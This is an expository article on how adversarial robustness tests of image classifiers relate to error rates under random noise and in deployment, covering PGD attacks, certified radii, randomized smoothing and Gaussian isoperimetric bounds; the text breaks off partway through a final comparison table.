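# Adversarial robustness tests and the real-world error rates of learned models

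## Two questions about a model's errors

An adversarial robustness test searches for a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. An error rate is the share of inputs in a stated collection that the model gets wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues date the study of attacks on learning systems to 2004 in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), but interest in tiny changes, often too small for a person to notice, began about ten years later with work on image recognition. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. They became such a popular subject that writers often used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably, as Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). That usage obscures a difference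 that matters to anyone who wants to know how often a model will be wrong in use.

Take one image classifier, a program that receives a photograph and returns a label such as "horse". To the program, a colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list of 3,072 numbers, one brightness value for each pixel in each of three colours, and such a list is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The error set, written $E$, consists of all the points at which the classifier returns a wrong label. (Ford and colleagues, whose notation this is, consider only real pictures and altered versions of them, and assume that the alteration leaves the correct label as it was.)

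An adversarial test is meant to determine whether a picture $x$ is close to the error set $E$, meaning that $d(x,E)\le\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, where $d(x,E)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $E$. An error rate is the probability $P_{x\sim q}[x\in E]$ that a picture drawn from some distribution $q$ falls in the error set. It depends on $q$, even when the model and its error set stay the same. A picture can be close to the error set even when that set has a low probability under $q$, so a small distance is little evidence of a high error rate.

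### Searching for an error

A tester must first decide how large a change still counts as small. This limit is the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, and testers usually measure the change with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single length. For a change $\delta$ with components $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ the two common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

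The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the tester change every value in the picture by up to 8 steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change, and a tester with an $\ell_2$ budget can concentrate it in a few places or spread it thinly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Changing all 3,072 values of the small photograph by 8 steps gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, so a change within one budget may well exceed the other.

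Researchers keep budgets small because a slight change should leave the picture's content unchanged, so any change of label must be the model's mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues state this assumption in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They concede that norm budgets match real threats imperfectly, but defend them as precise enough to support careful work.

Nobody can try every change within the budget, so testers use the model's own gradients as a guide. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that works from gradients alone. A classifier of this kind has a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. Calculus gives the direction in which a slight change to each input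 value raises the loss. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the loss-raising direction and, if that breaks the budget, returns to the nearest allowed point:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each component, and $\Pi$ projects the result back onto the allowed region. After a set number of steps, the tester checks the label the model assigns, then usually repeats the process from other random starting points.

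If an attack finds a picture that the model labels wrongly, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on that picture. If the label is still right when the attack ends, only that search has failed, and errors may remain. The loss has many separate peaks, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have missed an isolated higher one. Some defences degrade the gradients, a problem Carlini and colleagues discuss as gradient masking, and the attack then stops working although all the errors may still be there. Software bugs can have the same effect. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) criticises public libraries for rewriting attack code without checking it against the original.

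A certificate removes this doubt within its own range. It is a proof that the model's label stays constant at every point within some distance of $x$, so that if the label at $x$ is correct, no error lies inside. That distance is the certified radius. Some certification methods are exact and determine whether an error exists within a given radius, but by 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, none had scaled beyond networks of moderate size. Conservative methods scale better, at the price of sometimes declining to certify a region that in fact contains no error. A certified radius is therefore a lower limit on the distance to the nearest error, while a successful attack supplies an upper limit, and the true distance is somewhere between them. (Cohen and colleagues' own method takes a vote over many noisy copies of the picture. Its certificate covers the voting classifier, which may behave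 differently from the original, and because it rests on sampling it holds with high probability and not with certainty.)

Testers summarize an attack on a whole test set with two figures. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both with and without the attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an error within the budget, though usage varies. Cinà and colleagues divide by all the inputs in the dataset, so inputs the model misclassified before the attack also count as successes. Both figures depend on $\varepsilon$ and on the quality of the attack, so a better attack can lower a model's robust accuracy even if the model hasn't changed.

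Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on a set of examples. In adversarial training it first runs an attack such as PGD on each example, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered version. In symbols, it looks for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

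where the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. A very small value of the whole expression would guarantee that hardly any input had an error within the budget. In practice the attack finds only an approximate maximum, so adversarial training by itself comes with no certificate.

### Measuring how often errors occur

To measure frequency, the tester replaces the attacker with chance. This takes a perturbation distribution, which is a stated rule for drawing random changes. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is the most common: each value moves by an independent random amount, within $\sigma$ of zero about two times in three. The noise error rate at a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ is

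$$P_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier. If 20 out of 1,000 noisy copies of a picture get a wrong label, the estimate is 2%. One minus this rate is the probabilistic robustness, a notion whose formal definition *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits to Webb and colleagues in 2018. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, read it as a long-run frequency: the proportion of changes that leave the label right in an endless series of independent draws. The figure means nothing until someone names the distribution, and often nobody knows the right one. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for that case.

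Cameras have other troubles than Gaussian noise. A corruption benchmark is a test set that researchers make by applying synthetic damage of several kinds to ordinary test pictures. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and applied 15 types of corruption, among them fog, frost, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions $c$ from a set $C$,

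$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)}(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

and contrast it with adversarial robustness, where a minimum over small changes takes the place of the average. The distribution over $C$ is supposed to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. The benchmark's headline score does not go that far. It gives all 15 types equal weight, and few cameras meet frost as often as they meet JPEG compression. It also divides the model's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet, which makes it a comparison between models and not an error rate that any user would experience.

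All of these pictures are synthetic. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reserves the term "natural distribution shift" for datasets of unmodified images. One such dataset is ImageNetV2, for which researchers repeated the original ImageNet test set's collection process to get new photographs for the same labels. *WILDS* (2020) offers a more practical case, the camera traps that ecologists use to photograph wild animals. A model trained on images from existing cameras is used on images from new ones, where the light, camera angle, vegetation and mix of animals all differ. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that replaces its X-ray machine, which also creates a shift. The usual measure is plain accuracy on the new data.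 Taori and colleagues compare this with the accuracy expected from the model's performance on the original test set, and call the surplus "effective robustness".

The deployment error rate is the share of inputs met in actual use that the model gets wrong. Suppose the inputs come in kinds, that kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of use, and that the model errs on a share $e_i$ of that kind. Then

$$\text{deployment error rate}=\sum_i w_i\,e_i .$$

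The list of shares $w_i$ is the operational profile. For a camera-trap model, it would include the share of frames with no animal and the share taken at night. An adversarial test supplies neither the $w_i$ nor the $e_i$.

### One classifier with four scores

This example and its numbers are invented. A recycling plant uses a model to tell glass bottles from plastic ones. Its engineers test the model on 1,000 photographs, 900 of clean bottles and 100 of dirty ones. The model misclassifies 27 of the clean bottles (3%) and 23 of the dirty ones (23%).

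| Score | What the engineers count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Correct labels on the 1,000 test photographs | 950, or 95% |
| Robust accuracy | Test photographs with a correct label before and after PGD, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 285, or 28.5% |
| Noise error rate | Wrong labels on 95,000 noisy copies of the 950 correctly labelled photographs, $\sigma=0.05$ | 1,900, or 2% |
| Error in use | Wrong labels on 20,000 bottles at the plant | 1,800, or 9% |

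The attack success rate is 70%, since PGD finds an error near 665 of the 950 photographs. The 9% error in use comes from the mix of clean and dirty bottles, not from PGD or noise. On the plant's conveyor belt 30% of the bottles are dirty, against 10% in the test set. The model misclassifies 3% of clean bottles and 23% of dirty ones, so its error in use is $0.7\times3\%+0.3\times23\%=9\%$. If the company moves the same model to a plant that washes its bottles first, the error in use drops to 3%. The other three scores stay the same, because the model's parameters have not changed.

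If the engineers retrain the model so that PGD finds errors near only 190 of the 950 photographs, robust accuracy rises to 76%. But if the new model still mislabels dirty bottles at the old rate, the error rate at the plant stays at 9%.

A model can also do well on one of robust accuracy and the noise error rate and badly on the other. Each of the 950 photographs might have a part of the error set within the budget that is so thin that random noise almost never lands in it. Robust accuracy would then be zero, and the noise error rate would be close to zero. Alternatively, the errors might begin just outside the budget in every direction. Robust accuracy would then be 95%, but noise with $\sigma=0.05$ moves about half of the values by more than 8 steps, so the noisy copies would almost always fall outside the budget, and the model could err on most of them.

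By definition, robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, but the definitions imply no other relation among the four scores. How close trained networks come to such extremes depends on the shape of their error sets. For instance, if the boundary of the error set is flat, one formula relates the noise error rate to the distance of the nearest error.

### Adversarial tests where nobody attacks

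For a spam filter, the difference between whether errors exist and how often they occur is a minor worry, because spammers will look for whatever errors exist. But people also run adversarial tests on systems they do not expect anyone to attack. Carlini and colleagues justify this by pointing out that random testing is poor at exposing rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, and if they miss it, the system looks the same as one that never fails. A deliberate search might catch it. They also argue that if even a powerful adversary cannot make the system misbehave, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness will not do so either. One of their examples is the vision system of a self-driving car.

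This is a good argument for changes within the adversary's budget. But rain, low sun and mud on the lens can change a picture by much more than 8 steps per value, and an adversary with a small budget has not searched changes that large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives an upper limit on the confidence that a benchmark run without failures can give a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Carlini and colleagues' argument also applies only when the adversary fails. When the adversary succeeds, the engineer learns that the car's vision can fail, but not whether it will fail daily or once in a billion frames.

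Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and faults that arise in operation (paragraph 4) and, separately, attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses (paragraph 5). Nolte and colleagues match research on non-adversarial robustness to paragraph 4 and research on adversarial robustness to paragraph 5. A developer who offers an attack result as evidence under paragraph 4 would need a further argument that the result is relevant to errors and faults in operation.

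Some engineers leave adversarial attacks out of their tests when an attacker is unlikely. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) gives a safety argument for an autonomous system whose risk analysis found the likelihood of an attacker negligible. The argument requires evidence only about natural variation, such as sensor noise, provided that a team with the right expertise approves the omission. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) defends the principle on philosophical grounds. It argues that human judgement also fails in some adversarial cases, and that safety depends on whether an attack is likely enough where the model is used, not on whether one is possible. That seems right about attackers, but discarding adversarial tests would still be a mistake if models with errors close to ordinary inputs also tend to err often.

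## What geometry implies about errors in random noise

The distance to the nearest error and the share of the surrounding space that errors fill are separate properties of the error set. To infer one from the other, a tester has to assume or prove something about the set's shape. The simplest assumption is that the set has a flat boundary.

### A flat boundary

Suppose the error set $E$ is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. (A linear classifier with two labels has such an error set around any picture it gets right. It compares a weighted sum of the input values with a threshold.) A correctly classified picture $x_0$ lies at distance $d$ from the boundary, and $w$ is the direction, of length 1, that leads straight there. A change $\delta$ causes an error exactly when it carries the picture at least $d$ in that direction, that is, when $w\cdot\delta\ge d$.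 If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then $w\cdot\delta$ is a single Gaussian number, also of standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the direction and however many dimensions there are. The noise error rate $\mu$ is therefore

$$\mu=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{or, solved for the distance,}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ is negative for rates below one half.

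Ford and colleagues work through a case with an error rate of $\mu=1\%$ in noise with $\sigma=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.33$, a flat boundary puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt n$ for $n$ input values. For the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, this is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the error. In three dimensions it would be only 0.17, less than the distance to the error. The formula for $d$ does not include the dimension. As the dimension grows, only the part of the noise parallel to the boundary gets longer, and that part does not cause errors.

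The rate depends very steeply on the noise level. For a flat boundary at the same distance of 0.23:

| $\sigma$ | In brightness steps (of 255) | Typical length of the noise | Noise error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 2.77 | 1.6 in a million |
| 0.1 | 26 | 5.54 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 11.1 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 102 | 22.2 | 28% |

An adversarial test gives the same result in every row. The steepness also makes the formula sensitive to the quality of the attack. If an attack misses the nearest error and finds one further away, the formula underestimates the error rate. At $\sigma=0.05$, an attack that overstates the distance by 20% lowers the estimated rate from 1.6 errors in a million to roughly one in 80 million.

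### Random directions and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how far a picture must move in a random direction before its label changes. For a linear classifier, this distance is of the order of $\sqrt n$ times the distance to the nearest label change. That factor is about 55 for the small photograph and close to 400 for the larger pictures in their experiments. They call this a blessing of dimensionality, because a classifier can withstand a good deal of random noise even at pictures very close to its boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field, report that trained networks behave similarly. The boundary is far from the picture in most random cross-sections, but virtually every picture has some direction in which the boundary is very near.

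Fawzi and colleagues start from a nearby error and use the $\sqrt n$ ratio to explain why random noise seldom reaches it. Ford and colleagues use the same ratio to explain why an attack finds an error so close, given a measurable error rate in noise. Someone who has only an adversarial result is in the same position as Fawzi and colleagues, so the ratio is a reason for them not to expect frequent errors in mild noise.

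Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, semi-random noise, in which an adversary searches a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions for the smallest change that alters the label. That change is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as large as the smallest one in the full $n$-dimensional space. If the adversary controls only 1% of the dimensions, the factor is 10, so for the small photograph an error at 0.23 implies another at about 2.3 within the random subspace. In one demonstration, they allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, which left one dimension free in about 228. A combination too faint to see changed the picture's label to "pineapple".

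Neural networks have curved boundaries, and Fawzi and colleagues extend their result to these only when the curvature is small enough. They measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from either side and taking the radius of the tightest fit. For an adversary confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, their theorem requires that radius to be at least about 500 times the distance from the picture to the boundary. The requirement grows stricter as the subspace shrinks towards a single random direction. They could not compute the curvature of real networks, so they looked at two-dimensional slices. These seemed flat enough for subspaces with about a thousandth of the dimensions, but Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that the curvature of a slice is not the quantity in the theorem.

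The condition is so strict because noise moves the picture a long way sideways, and over that distance even a gentle bend can shift the boundary substantially. In the small photograph example, $\sigma=0.1$ and the nearest error is 0.23 away. Suppose the boundary is part of a sphere of radius 100, which is longer than the longest diagonal of the space of such pictures, 55. Over a sideways distance of 5.54, the sphere departs from its flat tangent by $5.54^2/(2\times100)\approx0.15$, a large part of the 0.23 distance to the nearest error. If the boundary curves around the picture, the noise error rate rises from 1% to over 21%. If it curves away, the rate falls to about 6 in 100,000. This example bends in all 3,071 sideways directions, and the rate would stay close to the flat case's 1% if the boundary bent in only a few of them. Measurements on several trained image classifiers come fairly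 close to the flat prediction, but an attack result alone can't show whether that prediction holds.

### One distance, any error rate

If the error set can have any shape, the error rate in noise can be near 0 or near 100% for the same distance between the clean picture and the nearest error. For example, let that distance be 0.23 and $\sigma$ be 0.1. If the error set is a single ball of radius 0.01, noise in 3,072 dimensions would practically never land in it, so $\mu$ would be practically zero. If the error set instead contains every point more than 0.23 from the picture, practically every noisy copy would be an error and $\mu$ would be almost 1, because the length of the noise is typically 5.54, with a standard deviation of only about 0.07.

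An attack with a budget of 0.3 would succeed in both cases, and one with a budget of 0.2 would fail in both. Even a perfect attack that measured the exact distance would give the same result in both. A proof that no error lies within 0.23 is also compatible with both extremes.

### A limit that holds for every error set

There is a theorem that needs no assumption about shape, provided the distance starts from a noisy copy of the picture and not from the clean original. It belongs to a family of results about efficient shapes. In the plane, a farmer who wants to enclose a given area with the least fence should make the field round. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson and then Borell published in the mid-1970s, answers a similar question about probability. Fix the chance $\mu$ that a noisy copy lands in a set $E$, and then enlarge $E$ by adding every point within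 distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Half-spaces gain the least probability from this enlargement. In symbols, when $x$ is a noisy copy drawn from $\mathcal N(x_0,\sigma^2I)$,

$$P\big[d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\varepsilon/\sigma\big).$$

Setting $\varepsilon=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ makes the right-hand side $\Phi(0)$, or one half, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. Ford and colleagues state this in terms of the median. The median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, with equality when the error set is a half-space.

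This is the same expression as before, but it is now a limit that holds for any model. If a model errs on 1% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.1$, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. Even at an error rate of one in a million, at least half lie within 0.48. If a model makes errors in noise, a typical noisy copy therefore has an error nearby. The clean picture is an atypical point in this distribution, 5.54 away from nearly all of its noisy copies, and the theorem does not limit its distance to the error set.

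Measuring distance from noisy copies distinguishes the two counterexamples above, in which the nearest error is equally far from the clean picture. When the only errors are in a tiny isolated region, a typical noisy copy is more than 5 away from them. When the errors fill everything beyond 0.23 from the clean picture, a typical noisy copy is itself an error, so its distance is zero.

This opens a way to argue from distances to error rates. Suppose somebody proves that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at least $r$. The inequality puts that median at no more than $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so $r\le-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, and hence

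$$\mu\le\Phi(-r/\sigma).$$

With $r=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.1$ the limit is $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 errors in 10 million noisy copies.

This method can require far fewer samples than counting errors. Suppose a tester draws ten noisy copies and proves for each that the label is right and stays right within a distance of 0.5. If fewer than half of all noisy copies allowed such a proof, the chance of ten successes in a row would be below 1 in 1,024. The tester can therefore be about 99.9% confident that the error rate is within the limit of 3 in 10 million. To reach the same confidence by counting errors, the tester would need to run about 24 million noisy copies without finding an error.

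An attack cannot replace the proof, because it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. If PGD finds its nearest error 0.6 away from the median noisy copy, the true median distance may be 0.6 or 0.05. The formula gives a maximum error rate of one in a billion for a distance of 0.6, but 31% for 0.05. An attack that finds no error within its budget does not rule out a nearby one either. Finding an error also does not set a minimum for $\mu$, because the error may belong to a region as small as the isolated ball.

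In practice, robustness proofs often cover too small a distance to give a useful limit on the noise error rate. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extended the inequality to other norms, including $\ell_\infty$, and to correlated Gaussian noise. For independent noise, if half of the noisy copies are provably free of errors within an $\ell_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$, the noise error rate is at most $\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)$. At the common budget of 8/255, this limit is about 38% for $\sigma=0.1$ and about 0.085% for $\sigma=0.01$.

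The bound is weaker for noise that moves many pixels together. For $\ell_2$ distances, the extended inequality replaces $\sigma$ with the noise's largest standard deviation in any direction. For example, random changes in lighting might raise or lower all 3,072 values by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each value varies as much as it does under independent noise of $\sigma=0.1$, but the standard deviation in the direction in which all the values rise together is $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}=5.54$. A proved median distance of 0.5 then limits the error rate to 46%, compared with 3 in 10 million under independent noise. Disturbances outside the laboratory often resemble the lighting example more than independent noise, and a small proved distance implies very little about the errors they cause.

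### Randomized smoothing

The vote over noisy copies that Cohen and colleagues analyse, known as randomized smoothing, uses the half-space formula to produce a proof. The smoothed classifier $g$ gives a picture the label that the original, or base, classifier $f$ would return most often under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ returns the leading label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, then $g$ returns the leading label everywhere within an $\ell_2$ distance of

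$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If there are only two labels, or if the tester cautiously gives all the remaining probability to the runner-up, this becomes $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, if $\sigma=0.25$ and $f$ labels 99% of the noisy copies "horse", the certified radius is $0.25\times2.33\approx0.58$.

Many different classifiers label 99% of the noisy copies "horse". Cohen and colleagues show that, among these, shifting the picture by $\delta$ most reduces the share of votes for "horse" when the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. In this worst case, the share after the shift is $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This radius is the largest that can be guaranteed, because for any longer shift, some base classifier with the same probabilities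 would cause $g$ to change its label.

A noise error rate of $\mu=1-p_A$ thus gives $g$ a certified radius of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which would be the distance to the nearest error of $f$ if the boundary were flat. If $f$ is linear, then $f$ and $g$ are the same classifier, and an error does lie just beyond the radius. If $f$ is a neural network, it may have an error right beside the picture. The guarantee covers only $g$, whose vote hardly changes when $f$ is wrong at a few points there. An engineer who certifies the smoothed model but installs the base model, perhaps to avoid classifying many noisy copies for each prediction, has no certificate for the installed system.

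Smoothing uses the error rate of $f$ in noise to calculate a distance for $g$, whereas somebody with an adversarial result has a distance and wants an error rate. The calculation can be reversed. If $g$ labels a picture correctly and has a certified radius of 0.5 around it, from smoothing with $\sigma=0.25$, then $f$ errs on at most $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, of noisy copies at that $\sigma$. But this only recovers the measurement used to compute the certificate.

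Certifying a large radius takes many samples, because $p_A$ must be very close to 1 and the tester has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues calculate that even if $f$ returned the same label everywhere, certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence would take on the order of 100,000 noisy copies of one picture. On a sample of 500 unaltered ImageNet photographs, smoothing with $\sigma=0.25$ gave a classifier that was correct on 67% and certifiably correct within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With $\sigma=1.0$, they could certify 12% of the photographs at a radius of 3.0, but the classifier was correct on only 44%.

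### How much noise a certified ball covers

A certificate around the clean picture also directly limits the error rate in noise, because noise inside the certified ball cannot cause an error. But noise typically has length $\sigma\sqrt n$, so a ball of radius $r$ covers typical noise only up to $\sigma=r/\sqrt n$. For a radius of 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions, that is $0.5/55.4\approx0.009$, or a little over 2 brightness steps out of 255, which few people would notice.

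The coverage ends abruptly because the length of the noise varies so little. At $\sigma=0.008$ the typical length is 0.44, and essentially every noisy copy lies inside the ball. At $\sigma=0.01$ the typical length is 0.55, and essentially every copy lies outside. The certificate does not apply there, so the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. To cover $\sigma=0.1$, the radius would have to exceed 5.54. Larger pictures need a larger radius to cover the same noise. For an ImageNet photograph with 224 pixels on each side, even the radius of 3.0 covers noise only up to about $\sigma=0.008$.

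The same kind of certificate is far more informative when the tester applies it to noisy copies. If at least half of the noisy copies have a certified radius of 0.5, the error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ is at most 3 in 10 million, whereas the same radius around the clean picture leaves that rate undetermined. This limit applies only if the tester can obtain the certificates for the model in question, which would not be possible if the model's accuracy collapsed in noise of that strength.

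### From ordinary test errors to nearby errors

All these results concern noise around a single picture. Related theorems use the distribution of the inputs themselves instead of the noise distribution, which connects adversarial distance to the ordinary error rate. If such a theorem held for photographs, the argument from proved distances to error rates would also apply to unaltered photographs.

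In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task for which they could prove a relationship between a model's error rate and the distance to its nearest error. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack restricted to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. An attack can therefore find errors near typical inputs even when the error rate is below one in 10 million.

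A simpler network in the same study shows how this can happen. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one per axis, and it makes no errors only if every coefficient is between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random test points. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small average out. But an attack can push the point towards the axes where the coefficients are worst.

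For a model with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt n$. The error set that maximises this distance is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions most of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost that far. In 500 dimensions, their approximation to the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for one in 10 million, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 slightly more than doubles the distance. They trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and where the error rate was high enough to measure, the distances were close to the limit.

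Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved a more general version in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. They call a distribution of inputs concentrated if any set that holds at least half of the probability has nearly all the remaining probability close by. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than $b$ from such a set. They showed that if a model's error rate exceeds $\alpha(b)$, more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error. To see why, suppose that at least half of the inputs were further than $b$ from every error. Then at most a share $\alpha(b)$ of inputs could lie further than $b$ from this group. Since the errors make up a larger share, at least one would have to lie within $b$ of the group, which is a contradiction.

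Many textbook distributions are concentrated, including any distribution with independent components when distance is the number of components changed. With 10,000 independent components and an error rate of 1%, an adversary who can change about 230 components in each input can cause errors on at least half of the inputs. Conversely, if at least half of the inputs provably have no error within distance $b$, the ordinary error rate is at most $\alpha(b)$, a bound that is useful to engineers deploying a model.

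But photographs do not come from a sphere, and their pixels are not independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the distribution of images is concentrated. Gilmer and colleagues tried MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical error set by cutting off one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. This set holds 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A network they trained had a test error rate of 0.7%, but its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3, much closer than that error rate required.

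Later estimates for photographs agree. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to search real data for error sets that gain few inputs when enlarged. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fixed the error set at 5% of the pictures, in line with the error rates of good classifiers at the time. Prescott and colleagues improved the search and, for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, raised the estimate of the highest robust accuracy that concentration would permit from about 82% to above 93%, though they did not produce a classifier that reaches it. They concluded that concentration is not the main cause of existing models' vulnerability. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) objects that the calculation ignores the labels, so the error sets it finds may not resemble the mistakes of any sensible classifier,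 and the highest achievable robust accuracy could be lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, judges that the sphere result is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

These estimates are discouraging for the inference from distance to error rate. If an error set containing 5% of the photographs can grow by 8/255 in every value and still contain less than 7% of them, then a model with a proved robust accuracy of 93% could still have an ordinary error rate of 5%. Any upper limit on the error rate inferred from that accuracy must therefore be at least 5%, which is hardly better than the 7% that follows from the definitions alone.

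## Attacks and random noise compared on the same model

A tester can check whether the half-space formula describes trained networks by comparing an attack with random noise on the same picture. Two studies made this comparison and seem to disagree, but they used noise of different lengths. Ford and colleagues (2019) used noise many times longer than the attack and concluded that attacks find errors at about the distance that the error rate under noise predicts. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, used noise of the same length as the attack and concluded that many successful attacks reveal little about random noise.

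### Distances to the nearest error

For each test picture, Ford and colleagues looked for the noise level $\sigma$ at which the model mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary between correct and incorrect labels were flat, the nearest error would be $2.33\sigma$ away. They compared this distance with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1. Their models classified CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures. Some were trained normally, some were trained on noisy pictures, and one CIFAR-10 model was trained adversarially.

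Most of the results lie close to the flat prediction. The adversarially trained model deviates from it most, with errors further away than the formula predicts. An engineer who put that model's attack distance into the formula would get a noise error rate below the true 1% and so underestimate the risk.

Each point on their plot gives the medians for 50 pictures, so the fit for single pictures is looser than it looks on the plot. They also fixed the error rate at 1%, which leaves the formula untested at the much lower rates that matter in safety work. In a second comparison, they ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each picture and compared the median distance with the limit from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The distances came close to that limit, which a half-space reaches exactly. This is further evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat, as long as PGD did not miss errors that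 were much closer.

A prediction that is roughly right about the distance can still be badly wrong about the error rate, because the rate depends so steeply on the distance. Ford and colleagues give enough detail on three examples to calculate the error rate from the distance and the distance from the error rate. The last column shows the rate an engineer would infer from the attack alone.

| Picture and wrong label | $\sigma$ | Error rate in noise | Distance if the boundary were flat | Distance of the PGD error | Rate inferred from the PGD distance |
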